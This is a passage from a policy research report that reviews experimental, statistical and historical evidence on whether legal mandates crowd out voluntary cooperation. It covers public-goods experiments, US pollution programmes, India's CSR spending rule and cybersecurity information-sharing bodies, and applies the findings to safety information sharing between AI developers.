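| Severe law, imposed by the experimenters | 93% |
| Mild law, after the group voted for it | 64% |
| No law, after the group voted against a mild one | 22% |

The mild law neither significantly raised contributions nor lowered them when it was imposed. The same law worked much better when a majority had voted for it. Tyran and Feld compared people who had voted the same way, to check whether this was because generous people both voted for the law and contributed more. Contributions varied with the outcome of the vote, but little with a person's own vote. In groups that adopted the mild law, its opponents contributed 68% and its supporters 62%. In groups that rejected it, opponents contributed 23% and supporters 17%.

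The reason seems to be what students expected of one another. They expected the other two members to contribute about 95% of the maximum when both had voted for the law, but only about a quarter when neither had. Students who expected more from others also gave more themselves, which economists call conditional cooperation. *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006) reports the same contrast between imposed and chosen laws. The students played only once, though, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have stayed optimistic after seeing others cheat.

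A stated duty can also affect behaviour apart from its penalty. Galbiati and Vertova (2007), in *Behavioural Effects of Obligations*, asked 108 students in Siena to contribute to a common fund in groups of six. The required minimum was 0%, 20% or 80% of each student's money, depending on the session. Every session had the same small chance of inspection and the same rate of rewards and penalties. These were too weak to make contributing profitable, so a selfish student would have given nothing in any session. Yet contributions differed significantly with the stated minimum. It changed both what students expected others to give and how much they were willing to give at any particular level of contributions by others.

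*How laws affect behavior* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2014) found that obligations had a sizeable effect on contributions even without incentives. When the experimenters added weak incentives, the combination supported high contributions. This contradicts the idea that a small penalty necessarily undermines a sense of duty. But the effect of a stated duty can fade. In the repeated games of *Obligations and cooperative behaviour in public good games* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2008), the size of the required minimum affected how fast contributions declined but did not stop them from declining. An unexpected increase in the minimum revived contributions only temporarily.

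Romaniuc, in *What Makes Law to Change Behavior?*, found that a small fine raised cooperation only briefly when experimenters presented it as a sign of what was good for the group. When they presented it as a payment for neutral behaviour, the improvement lasted. This is close to the reverse of what should happen if a fine weakens cooperation by acting as a price, since describing it as a price should then make matters worse. The day-care result therefore does not hold for all small fines.

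Legal penalties can also affect how people police one another. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) describes an experiment in which legal sanctions partly crowded out participants' enforcement of social norms. The law still had a positive net effect, because people complied more and enforcement cost less. If regulation led AI companies to press one another less, that would also be crowding out, but it would be harmful only if the regulator failed to make up for the lost pressure.

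### Payments for blood and conservation

Research on payments is less relevant to mandates, but it offers larger field studies of whether money displaces public spirit. In an early study cited by Cardenas and colleagues, Upton offered payment to some previous blood donors in Denver and Kansas City and found that those not offered payment gave at a substantially higher rate. *Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) reached the opposite conclusion using records from nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and a field experiment. Rewards raised donations without increasing the share of donors who were ineligible to give. But much of the increase came from people who would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive without rewards. Similarly, a law that rewards companies for sharing information with one body may draw reports away from another.

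Experiments with conservation payments can show what happens when an incentive ends. In *Temporary PES do not crowd-out and may crowd-in*, Moros, Vélez and colleagues (2023) tested temporary payments to individuals or groups of land users in Colombia. Conservation did not fall below the level expected without payments, and may have risen above it. *In-kind Conservation Payments Crowd in Environmental Values* reports that, in a randomised trial in Bolivia, payments in goods strengthened environmental values and support for government intervention. Both results show that temporary incentives do not inevitably cause the lasting harm that Gneezy and Rustichini found, though neither rules it out.

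### When a rule weakens or reinforces a motive

Bowles and Polania-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed fifty experiments and found that incentives sometimes strengthen people's willingness to cooperate but more often weaken it, an effect called crowding out. They point out that people draw conclusions about whoever sets an incentive. Someone held to a required minimum may conclude that the person who set it expects the worst of them, and become less willing to be generous. When a group votes for a rule, however, its members learn that the others intend to cooperate.

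People also infer from an incentive what kind of situation they are in. The parents in Haifa may have taken the fine as the price of a service, while the students in Siena seem to have taken a required minimum as showing what they owed the group. Bowles and Polania-Reyes add that some people dislike control even when they share its aim, and that incentives can shape the preferences people learn over time. Because none of these effects depends only on the size of the payment, two laws with the same fine could affect motivation differently if one expresses a shared standard and the other treats everyone it covers as a suspect.

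### From people to companies

A company has no feelings, and its board weighs profit and legal risk. The will to cooperate, m, may therefore already be close to zero in its decisions, in which case a mandate could hardly reduce it. The experimental results most likely to hold for companies are those that purely self-interested people would also produce.

One of these is the second explanation of the Haifa result, which Gneezy and Rustichini support with a formal model in which the parents are rational and entirely selfish. An AI developer may likewise share warnings partly because it does not know how legislators would react if they discovered that it had concealed a danger. If a new statute sets a small fixed fine for concealment and the developer expects no other consequence, it may share less. Repealing the statute would not restore the old uncertainty. The danger is greatest when the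 fine is small and nothing else is likely to follow. Lawmakers can reduce it by keeping a heavier sanction in reserve, as the French city did.

Conditional cooperation should also carry over to AI companies, since a company's decision to cooperate depends partly on what it expects from its peers. When developers publicly support a reporting law, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, they may raise their rivals' expectations much as the Swiss students' votes did. Rivals have grounds to be sceptical, though, because a company can support a law for commercial or political reasons. The law in Tyran and Feld's experiment also required the contribution itself, whereas a reporting law requires companies to report incidents to an authority. A developer that expects its rivals to file those reports has little reason to conclude that they will send it details of a new jailbreak.

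The findings about distrust and shame are more relevant to the people inside companies. A safety researcher who tells a counterpart at another company about a strange test result may do so from professional duty or friendship, and could react to a rule much as an experimental subject would. If the rule treated informal contact as a likely offence, the researcher might stop volunteering information even where the rule did not apply. But most of the duties fall on the employer, and researchers may welcome a duty that strengthens their case for disclosure inside the company. The law would then make them more motivated to share. These experiments don't show which response would be more common.

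Staff goodwill also matters only where staff have some discretion. If a company's lawyers must approve every message, a researcher's motives have little effect on what rivals receive. Motivational crowding out is therefore most plausible in informal conversations and in the effort people put into explaining a finding. A count of formal exchanges would miss most of both. Researchers could test for crowding out by showing safety staff at several companies the same ambiguous finding, randomly varying whether a reporting law applied, and asking what they would tell a colleague at another company.

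It would also matter when researchers measured cooperation. The Colombian villagers obeyed the new rule at first but had largely stopped within nine rounds, while the Haifa parents took several weeks to settle into being late. Researchers who surveyed AI companies in the first months after a law took effect could mistake initial caution for a lasting rise or fall in cooperation.

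## Statistical studies of companies under voluntary programmes and new mandates

Economists and management scholars have used records of companies' pollution, spending and admissions to regulators to study whether voluntary programmes change what companies do and, less often, how new laws affect voluntary effort. Most of this work is about pollution in the United States, where factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, since the late 1980s. Researchers can use this data to compare members of a voluntary programme with other companies.

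### Why members and outsiders are hard to compare

Suppose the members of a programme cut their pollution by 10% a year while other companies cut theirs by 4%. The gap of 6 percentage points has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the programme + gap that would have existed anyway

If companies joined to get credit for cleaner equipment they had already ordered, selection could account for the whole gap between members and outsiders. Selection can also make an effective programme look ineffective. Companies that struggle to reduce pollution may join to learn from others, and may still lag behind outsiders even if membership helps them.

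Comparing each company with itself over time is one way to separate the two parts. This removes lasting differences between companies, such as what they make. It fails if something else changes when a company joins, for example if a new chief executive signs the pledge and also replaces old equipment.

Another way is to use an instrument, something that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect its pollution. In the 33/50 programme described below, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first invited the 600 companies with the largest releases, and several researchers have used this early invitation as an instrument. They also have to account for how much each company polluted beforehand, because large polluters might have made bigger cuts anyway.

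Even a good correction can miss the effect of a regulatory threat. If a government hints that it will legislate unless emissions fall, every polluter has a reason to cut them, whether or not it joins a voluntary programme. Members and outsiders may then improve at the same rate, which would show that membership added little, even though the threat could have reduced emissions in both groups.

### The 33/50 programme

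In 1991, the EPA began writing to chief executives to ask them to cut releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals. It wanted the national total to fall by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. About 1,300 companies, which accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 emissions, agreed to take part. The programme had no penalty for refusing or dropping out and set no targets for individual companies. Members received publicity, certificates and a chance to learn how to reduce pollution. By the EPA's count, the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

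The EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme may explain little of the fall in releases of its 17 target chemicals between 1988 and 1995. More than a quarter of that fall had happened by 1991, the year the programme began, according to *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008). Two of the chemicals damage the ozone layer, and an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, was already phasing them out. Releases of those two fell by 86%, compared with 40% for the other 15. Companies also expected new federal standards for many of the chemicals and may have prepared for them early.

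In the first major evaluation, *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) studied the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993. After correcting for selection, they found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases. Joining also reduced companies' current return on investment but improved their expected long-run profitability. They concluded that companies had strong reasons to join, both to gain public recognition and to avoid liabilities and compliance costs under mandatory rules.

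Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, disputed this result. They followed manufacturers in 19 industry groups from 1991 to 1995 and attributed the decline to a trend independent of the programme. The programme's apparent effect disappeared once they accounted for cuts companies had made before it began and for changes that affected all companies in a given year. (This is Neha Khanna, not the Madhu Khanna who worked with Damon and with Bi.)

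Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals. The programme led to significant reductions in some industries but not others, and the results also varied by whether the pollution went into air, water or elsewhere. Innes and Sam, by contrast, found significant reductions across a broad range of manufacturers, both during the programme and in the three years after it.

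Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers counted participants. The EPA treated a company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. In Bi and Khanna's data, the participating companies owned 5,832 plants, but only 1,033 of them had joined. Researchers who counted every plant owned by a participating company therefore mixed the plants that had joined with a much larger number that had not.

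Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program on toxic releases*, used plant-level participation data and found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants between 1988 and 1995. The effect was weaker when they used company-level membership. In their 2008 draft, which covered 12,463 plants, the annual rate of reduction was 35% higher among participants. If other plants cut their releases by 10% a year, participants would have cut theirs by 13.5%. The improvement came from plants that joined in 1991. Plants that joined later did no better than those that stayed out.

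Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, also used plant-level data but found no effect. They studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 participating companies, comparing plants that had made their own commitment with plants that had not. Releases fell over these years, but a plant's own commitment was not associated with the fall.

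These two results are compatible because the comparisons differ. If a company that joined cut pollution at all its plants, Vidovic and Khanna would find no difference between plants with and without a commitment. Bi and Khanna's wider comparison could detect some of that effort, but it is more likely to be biased by differences between the companies that joined and those that did not. The 33/50 studies make it plausible that the programme helped in some industries and among early joiners, but they do not support crediting it with halving the country's emissions.

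Vidovic and Khanna report that two earlier plant-level studies found that plants were more likely to join the 33/50 programme if regulators had penalised them or inspected them more often under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Enforcement of existing law therefore seems to have encouraged companies to join a programme the law did not require. But plants under scrutiny may have joined to look cooperative, and joining did not guarantee that they would cut their emissions.

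Companies that did act tended to choose the methods the EPA liked least. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) followed about 12,000 plants from 1991 to 2013. The EPA preferred companies to avoid creating waste, then to recycle it, then to burn it for energy, and last to treat it, but it gave equal credit for a reduction by any method. During the programme, participants became 9–35% more likely to adopt each type of measure, depending on the measure, even for chemicals that the programme did not cover. After it ended, only the methods that deal with existing waste remained more common, and participants had shifted towards treatment.

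McGuire and colleagues call this shift a form of crowding out. It happened without a mandate, because the programme rewarded companies for reaching a numerical target that they could meet in several ways. A rule that counted the warnings AI developers send one another could have a similar effect if it gave routine messages the same weight as candid accounts of failures.

### Responsible Care and self-regulation without sanctions

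The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The industry's main trade association required its members to join. Members accepted codes of conduct that included continuing cuts in pollution beyond what the law required. Each year they sent the association a self-assessment of their progress, signed by the chief executive. Until 2002, the programme did not require outside certification of their performance and had no penalties for failing to carry out the codes.

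King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the codes changed members' behaviour. In a comparison that did not correct for selection, members reduced pollution more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each plant with itself over time, they found no statistically significant effect. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

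King and Lenox's comparison over time rested on few cases, because few plants changed their membership status. They also relied on companies' reports of changes in output, which were unreliable. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the form.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger returned to the question in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, with data on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001. They used the number of employees as a rough measure of a plant's size. A company decides on membership for all its plants at once, so conditions at its other plants can serve as an instrument for a plant's membership, provided that cleaner methods do not spread easily between plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership costs Dow less and it is more likely to join. If it does, its plant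 in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, even though nothing has changed there.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared Responsible Care members' plants with statistically equivalent plants and found that the programme did not, on average, reduce air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity. The simple averages favour members, whose plants cut this measure of pollution by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% at other plants. But in several versions of the analysis, membership increased it by 7–9%, about as much as the average plant cut in a year. A small group of plants improved because of the programme, but a much larger group got significantly worse.

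The tests also suggested that companies that found it harder to reduce pollution were more likely to join Responsible Care. Ignoring this would have made the programme look worse than it was, but its results were poor even after the correction.

Free riding is a likely reason, and *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists it among the challenges of industry self-regulation. Companies with poor records have the most to gain from belonging to a respected programme, and when nobody checks their progress, they can remain members without improving. Others have argued from the trade association's confidential documents that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

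The problem extends beyond the chemical industry. Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies from 1999 to 2007 and found that non-participants outperformed companies in self-monitored programmes by 24%, according to the trade magazine *Environmental Protection* (2008). Darnall blamed the lack of outside monitoring and the programmes' weak goals, since non-participants may have set themselves harder ones.

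These results suggest that V₀, the amount of cooperation without a mandate, can be low even when almost every large company has signed up. They do not show that a mandate would have increased it. The chemical companies were already subject to binding pollution laws, and Responsible Care was meant to add to them. A forum whose members judge their own contributions could have the same weakness, although a free rider may be easier to notice among six companies than among more than a thousand.

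### When companies keep promises to police themselves

The EPA's Audit Policy is meant to encourage companies to report their own violations. The agency waives or reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct them, an approach that Kaplow and Shavell's model supports. Companies that use the policy also commit to policing themselves in future, but this promise is easy to make and may be only symbolic.

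Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep a commitment to regulate themselves. Using data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, they tested whether compliance practices and results improved after a facility made this commitment. They paid particular attention to how regulators were treating each facility at the time.

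Facilities were more likely to keep their voluntary commitments when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. One reason may be that a closely monitored company is more likely to be caught breaking a commitment. Monitoring competitors may also help because a company that keeps an expensive commitment is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals cannot cut corners unnoticed. This resembles the argument that legal minimum standards for all companies can support voluntary effort.

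Facilities were less likely to keep their promises if they had made them under an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel distinguish enforcement that supports a company's own sense of obligation from enforcement that undermines it. A regulator can regularly inspect every plant in an industry without threatening to punish any that refuse to make a promise.

The result on threats could reflect a change in motivation, as in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, where some people gave less when a principal imposed a minimum on them. It could also reflect a change in which companies make promises. Without a threat, mostly companies that intend to improve will commit themselves. A threat also draws promises from companies that only want to get out of trouble, which makes the average promise less reliable even if the sincere companies behave as they would have anyway. In that case, the threat would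 not have crowded out real commitments.

Facilities with a history of poor compliance were also significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel therefore see self-regulation as a useful addition to traditional enforcement but not a replacement for it.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile eased their scrutiny of these companies, and Toffel and Short judged that the companies had earned this relief. An earlier version, from 2008, found the improvement only among facilities with clean records.

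Lighter inspection is an attractive reward for candour, but the two studies suggest that close surveillance is one of the conditions under which companies keep their promises. A regulator that eases inspection too far may therefore weaken the behaviour it is rewarding. Limiting the reward to companies with good records would reduce this risk.

The Audit Policy offered relief from penalties for disclosed violations, but companies were more likely to use it for breaches of reporting requirements than for more serious emissions violations. Large companies also used it more than small ones. A similar protection for AI developers might therefore produce many admissions of late paperwork and few of dangerous failures, unless it gave enough relief for serious incidents.

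For AI, these findings favour routine scrutiny of all frontier developers over pressure on one developer to sign a pledge. Placing outside evaluators at every company would be a form of surveillance, whereas telling one company to join a sharing scheme or face penalties would be an explicit threat. But the companies in these studies promised to obey environmental law and made their disclosures to a regulator. A company that becomes more honest with a regulator may still not share information with its competitors.

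### India's rule on social spending

India offers a more direct test because some companies were already doing voluntarily what a new rule later called for. Section 135 of the Companies Act of 2013 required companies above certain thresholds of size or profit to spend at least 2% of their net profit on corporate social responsibility (CSR), such as charitable projects, or explain why they had not. The early rule had no penalty for spending too little, so it was weaker than a mandate in the sense used here, but compliance was high.

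The thresholds separated companies the law covered from those it did not, and Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna (2016) used this division to study the rule's effects in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*. They also collected detailed spending figures by hand for a set of large companies. Companies that had been spending less than 2% increased their CSR activity after the rule took effect, while large companies that had been spending more than 2% reduced theirs.

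A rule can raise companies' total spending on social projects while making the more generous ones give less. Suppose ten companies each make a profit of 100. Five spend 0.5 on social projects and the other five spend 3, for a total of 17.5. If a rule then leads all ten to spend exactly 2, the total rises to 20, but all the spending above 2% of profit disappears.

Part of the fall among high spenders might have happened without the law. A company can exceed 2% in a given year because it made an unusually large donation or had unusually low profits, and its spending as a share of profit will tend to move back towards its normal level the following year. Companies may also have changed what they called social spending once the law defined it.

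Later research makes these explanations less likely to account for the whole fall. Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that companies covered by the rule that had previously engaged in CSR voluntarily reduced their spending. They also advertised more, probably to replace the reputation they had gained from giving, but their share prices and operating performance still declined. An unusually generous year before the law would not explain the increase in advertising.

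The fall may have been as much as 67% among companies that had previously given voluntarily, according to Columbia Business School's report of an earlier working paper by Rajgopal and Tantri. While many companies above the 2% minimum reduced their spending, the rule did not bring every large company up to it. The school reported that 37 of India's 100 largest companies were still spending less than 2% two years after the rule took effect.

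In their working paper, Rajgopal and Tantri suggested that the rule had reduced managers' own motivation to do good, but in the published article they emphasise that voluntary giving lost its value as a signal. After the rule, outsiders could no longer easily tell a generous company from one that was obeying the law. Executives' comments fit both accounts. One told a journalist that giving had once built the company's reputation but "now it's just about legal compliance". Another, according to Columbia Business School, said that boards now discussed whether an activity counted as CSR and met the legal requirements.

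A developer that publishes a safety policy voluntarily may gain a reputation for caution. If a law requires every developer to publish one, that advantage shrinks, and the developer may stop doing more than the law requires. A private warning to a rival earns little public credit, so a mandate would do little to reduce the reputational incentive to give one. If signalling explains the Indian result, the result therefore gives more reason to worry about public commitments than about confidential exchange. If managers instead came to treat the legal minimum as enough, confidential exchange would be at risk too.

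### Compulsory and voluntary disclosure

India's rule covered the same kind of activity that companies were already doing voluntarily. A reporting law for AI would usually require something different from what companies tell one another, so studies of disclosure are a closer comparison. A disclosure mandate can make companies' voluntary statements easier to check.

The Toxics Release Inventory, for example, required factories to publish their releases but did not itself require them to release less. Bi and Khanna suggest that bad publicity from the early figures may have led some companies to start cutting before the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme began. The figures also gave the EPA a baseline for that programme and let outsiders see whether members improved. Vidovic and Khanna relied on the inventory's figures because companies' voluntary reports can mislead. They cite Kim and Lyon, who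 found a strategic bias in the greenhouse gas reductions that companies chose to report to the US government.

One financial reporting mandate appears to have increased voluntary disclosure. Li and Yang (2016), in *Mandatory Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure*, studied the compulsory adoption of International Financial Reporting Standards, a common set of accounting rules. Compared with other companies, those that had to adopt the standards became more likely to publish earnings forecasts and published them more often. The law required better accounts but not forecasts, so this is crowding in of voluntary action beyond the mandate.

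Verification may explain part of this, alongside investors' demand for information. *Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure as Complements* (Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar, 2012) found that companies that spent more on auditing issued more frequent and more specific forecasts. Investors can check a forecast against the audited result that follows, which gives managers more reason to be accurate and investors more reason to believe the forecast. The finding is an association and does not show what a law would do.

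An AI reporting law could work similarly if the authority published or shared enough detail for other developers to check a company's warnings against what it had told the authority. But the incentives differ, because a manager who makes a credible forecast may attract investors, while a developer that gives a credible warning helps a competitor and may expose itself to legal risk.

### What the researchers measured

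Some of the studies' results show whether companies did what a law required, and others show what they did beyond it. Only the second kind can show whether regulation crowds out voluntary action.

| Setting | The act the law required | Acts beyond the law |
|---|---|---|
| 33/50 programme | Reporting toxic releases | Faster cuts in releases in some studies, no effect in others |
| Responsible Care | Meeting existing pollution rules | No average reduction in pollution from membership |
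| Audit Policy | Compliance improved more when regulators watched closely | Companies that disclosed violations voluntarily later improved their compliance |
| Indian spending rule | Companies below 2% spent more | Large companies above 2% spent less |
| Accounting standards | Companies adopted common accounting rules | Companies forecast their earnings more often |

Only the Indian and accounting studies track what happened to a voluntary act after a new mandate, and their results point in opposite directions. The difference may lie in how the required act related to the voluntary one. India required companies to give, which made voluntary giving less distinctive, whereas the accounting rules required companies to publish comparable results, which made voluntary forecasts more useful. By this reasoning, a law requiring AI developers to test their models would be less likely to displace warnings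 between developers than a law requiring those warnings. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule.

None of these researchers measured how candidly rival companies share information. They relied mostly on figures that companies publish or give to regulators, but companies usually keep their warnings to one another confidential. The figures are also amounts, such as kilograms of a chemical or rupees spent, and a count of warnings would be a poor measure of their value.

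Legal exposure and the loss of reciprocity, the two dangers that the Frontier Model Forum emphasises, are also largely missing from these studies. Cleaner production creates no evidence of wrongdoing, and a factory's emissions cuts have the same physical effect whether or not its competitors make cuts too. Members of 33/50 had a chance to share techniques for reducing pollution, but even the studies of that programme cover what companies released and how they reduced it, not what they told one another.

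## Histories of information-sharing bodies in cybersecurity, aviation and nuclear power

Banks, electric utilities, airlines and nuclear operators have exchanged warnings with their competitors for decades, often under binding safety rules. Their histories cover information sharing between companies, which the studies of pollution and charitable spending did not measure. The histories have no control groups, but some events come close to tests. For example, legal protections for sharing lapsed in one case for reasons unrelated to sharing, and in another the organisation that ran a sharing body gained the power to penalise its members.

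### How an ISAC works

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) lets companies in one sector share information about security threats. Suppose an analyst at a bank finds new malicious software attached to an email. She enters the sender's address, a digital fingerprint of the file and a short description in the ISAC's portal, and can withhold the bank's name. The ISAC's staff remove any other details that would identify the bank, check whether other members have seen the file, and add advice on blocking it. They then send members an alert, labeled to show how widely they may share it. Members load the fingerprint into their security software, and any that find the same file can reply.

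Anonymity reduces the risk of contributing, because a report of an attack can reveal a weakness to customers, plaintiffs or regulators. But it also prevents members from seeing which peers contribute, so only the ISAC's staff can spot a free rider. Recipients may also lose context they need to judge a warning.

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) go back to Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed in May 1998. Private companies ran most of the networks behind American banking, electricity and telecommunications, and the government wanted the companies' help in protecting those networks. The directive encouraged industry to set up a centre that would gather, analyse and anonymise reports, then pass the results to companies and the government. Clinton suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, as a possible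 model, and did not intend the centre to regulate companies or enforce the law. Joining was voluntary, but the directive reserved regulation for cases where the market failed to protect the public, so the first ISACs began under a mild regulatory threat.

Financial companies opened the first information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), now called FS-ISAC, in 1999. Since 2022, American banks have had to notify their main federal regulator of serious computer incidents within 36 hours. FS-ISAC still operates, so a reporting duty does not necessarily put an end to a sharing body. It is unknown whether its members stayed as candid, because there is no public count of useful warnings from before and after the rule.

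### The 2015 Act and its protections

American companies shared threat information for years under a mix of laws that left their lawyers unsure what they could safely share. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), Congress discussed the need for protection with the organisations concerned and then passed the Act of that name. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a malicious address or a method of defeating a security control, and "defensive measures" against them.

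Nobody can sue a company for sharing such information in line with the Act. Rivals that exchange it for security purposes do not breach antitrust law, though they still may not discuss prices. The law firm Hunton lists further safeguards for information shared with the government: the public cannot obtain it through freedom-of-information requests, sharing it does not waive legal privilege, and regulators cannot use it to punish lawful activities, though they can draw on it when they write security rules. In return, a company must remove personal information that it knows to be irrelevant to the threat. Companies incur no liability for choosing not to share.

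These protections have two gaps. They cover the indicator but not the attack behind it, so customers can still sue a bank for a breach using evidence from elsewhere. The bar on regulatory use covers only lawful activities, so it is least reassuring to a company that suspects it has broken a rule.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a short review by the audit office of Congress, concludes that the Act "positively contributed" to sharing between federal and non-federal bodies. It adds that non-federal bodies had no readily available way to share before the Act. ISACs had existed since 1999, so this claim is more plausible for automated exchange with the government than for exchange between companies. GAO shows that agencies built the tools the Act called for and followed its rules, but it does not estimate how much companies would have shared without them.

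Some companies still feared sharing information after ten years of legal protection. In the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the Department of Justice reported that some companies expected business and regulatory trouble from cooperating with law enforcement, and that some believed sharing could raise antitrust issues. Senior prosecutors generally could not recall a criminal case in which information shared under the Act had served as evidence. This is only partly reassuring, because many of the companies' fears concern regulators rather than prosecutors. But these findings suggest that lawyers can still believe q, the chance that sharing leads to a penalty, is high after a statute has reduced it.

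### What happened when the protections lapsed

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, after its ten-year term, and a government shutdown began the next day. Congress revived it on 12 November until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Long-term renewal had broad support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible, wanted it tied to an amendment restricting government pressure on social media companies. The lapse was therefore unrelated to how much companies were sharing, so it is a better test of the Act's effect on sharing than most changes in the law would be.

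A legal update on Mondaq warned that sharing might be "chilled" without protection from liability, disclosure, antitrust claims and regulatory use. Computer Weekly later judged that the lapse of the information-sharing law had a limited effect on data sharing. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, but he thought uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations from starting or expanding their sharing.

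This is weak evidence against the view that sharing collapses as soon as protection ends, because it rests on informed impressions and there is no public count of exchanges between companies during those six weeks. Companies also had reason to expect Congress to restore their protection. One bill introduced during the shutdown would have covered the gap retroactively, and *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that the extension signed on 3 February 2026 did cover it. A permanent repeal could have a larger effect.

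Daniel's distinction between established members and newcomers is plausible. A company that has shared information for years has contracts, trusted contacts and a record of receiving useful warnings, while one deciding whether to join has only its lawyers' estimate of the risk. If the distinction holds, legal protection matters most when a sharing scheme is new.

Daniel said that, around the time of the 2025 lapse, companies also received fewer alerts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that coordinates cyber defence, and he blamed cuts in staff and funding. A fall in the total number of warnings that year would therefore not show that companies had become less willing to share.

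The Act has survived on short extensions since then. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that the current extension runs to 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want protection until 2035. Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that on 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again.

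### Electricity: a sharing body inside an enforcer

In the electricity sector, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) both enforces binding rules and runs the ISAC. It began as a voluntary industry council and took on the ISAC after Clinton's directive. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and Congress decided that voluntary reliability standards were not enough. NERC began to enforce binding standards in 2007, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). A utility can be fined more than $1 million a day for a serious violation.

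Utilities that reported a problem to the ISAC were now telling a branch of the body that could penalise them. The Frontier Model Forum warns about a similar situation, in which taking part in a forum exposes a company to legal duties. NERC responded by separating the ISAC, now called the E-ISAC, from its enforcement work. E-ISAC staff may not pass what utilities tell them to colleagues who investigate violations.

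The separation protects what a utility tells the E-ISAC, but NERC's auditors can still find the same event in the utility's own records and penalise the utility for it. The separation is meant to keep qP, the expected penalty that sharing adds, close to zero.

The E-ISAC also receives mandatory reports. Under a NERC standard that took effect in 2021, utilities must notify it of certain cyberattacks and attempted attacks, within an hour for the most serious. FERC ordered the change after finding that there were no reportable incidents under the earlier standard in 2015 or 2016. That standard covered only attacks that compromised or disrupted a task needed for reliability, so utilities did not have to report attempts that others could have learned from. The E-ISAC can now combine mandatory reports with voluntary ones and warn the whole sector.

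Utilities also share more than the standards require. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General describes the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, in which devices at the edge of participants' networks collect signs of attack, which are then analyzed and used to warn others. Utilities that serve about three quarters of American electricity customers take part voluntarily. Extensive voluntary cooperation can therefore exist alongside a strict mandate.

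That does not show that the mandate increased cooperation. Attacks on utilities became more frequent and better known after 2007, which would have encouraged sharing anyway. No public data series covers voluntary reports to the ISAC both before and after the binding standards, so nobody can estimate V₀.

Compliance also takes up staff time. According to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, one cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Separating the E-ISAC from enforcement does not reduce this work. To reduce it, regulators would have to agree on a common report or accept one another's.

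### The fall in automated sharing

In 2016 CISA's predecessor launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free system through which government bodies and companies exchange machine-readable signs of attack. CISA needs a contributing company's consent to reveal its identity to other federal agencies. Auditors have published yearly figures for AIS, which is unusual for a sharing scheme. The figures appear in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees CISA.

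| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
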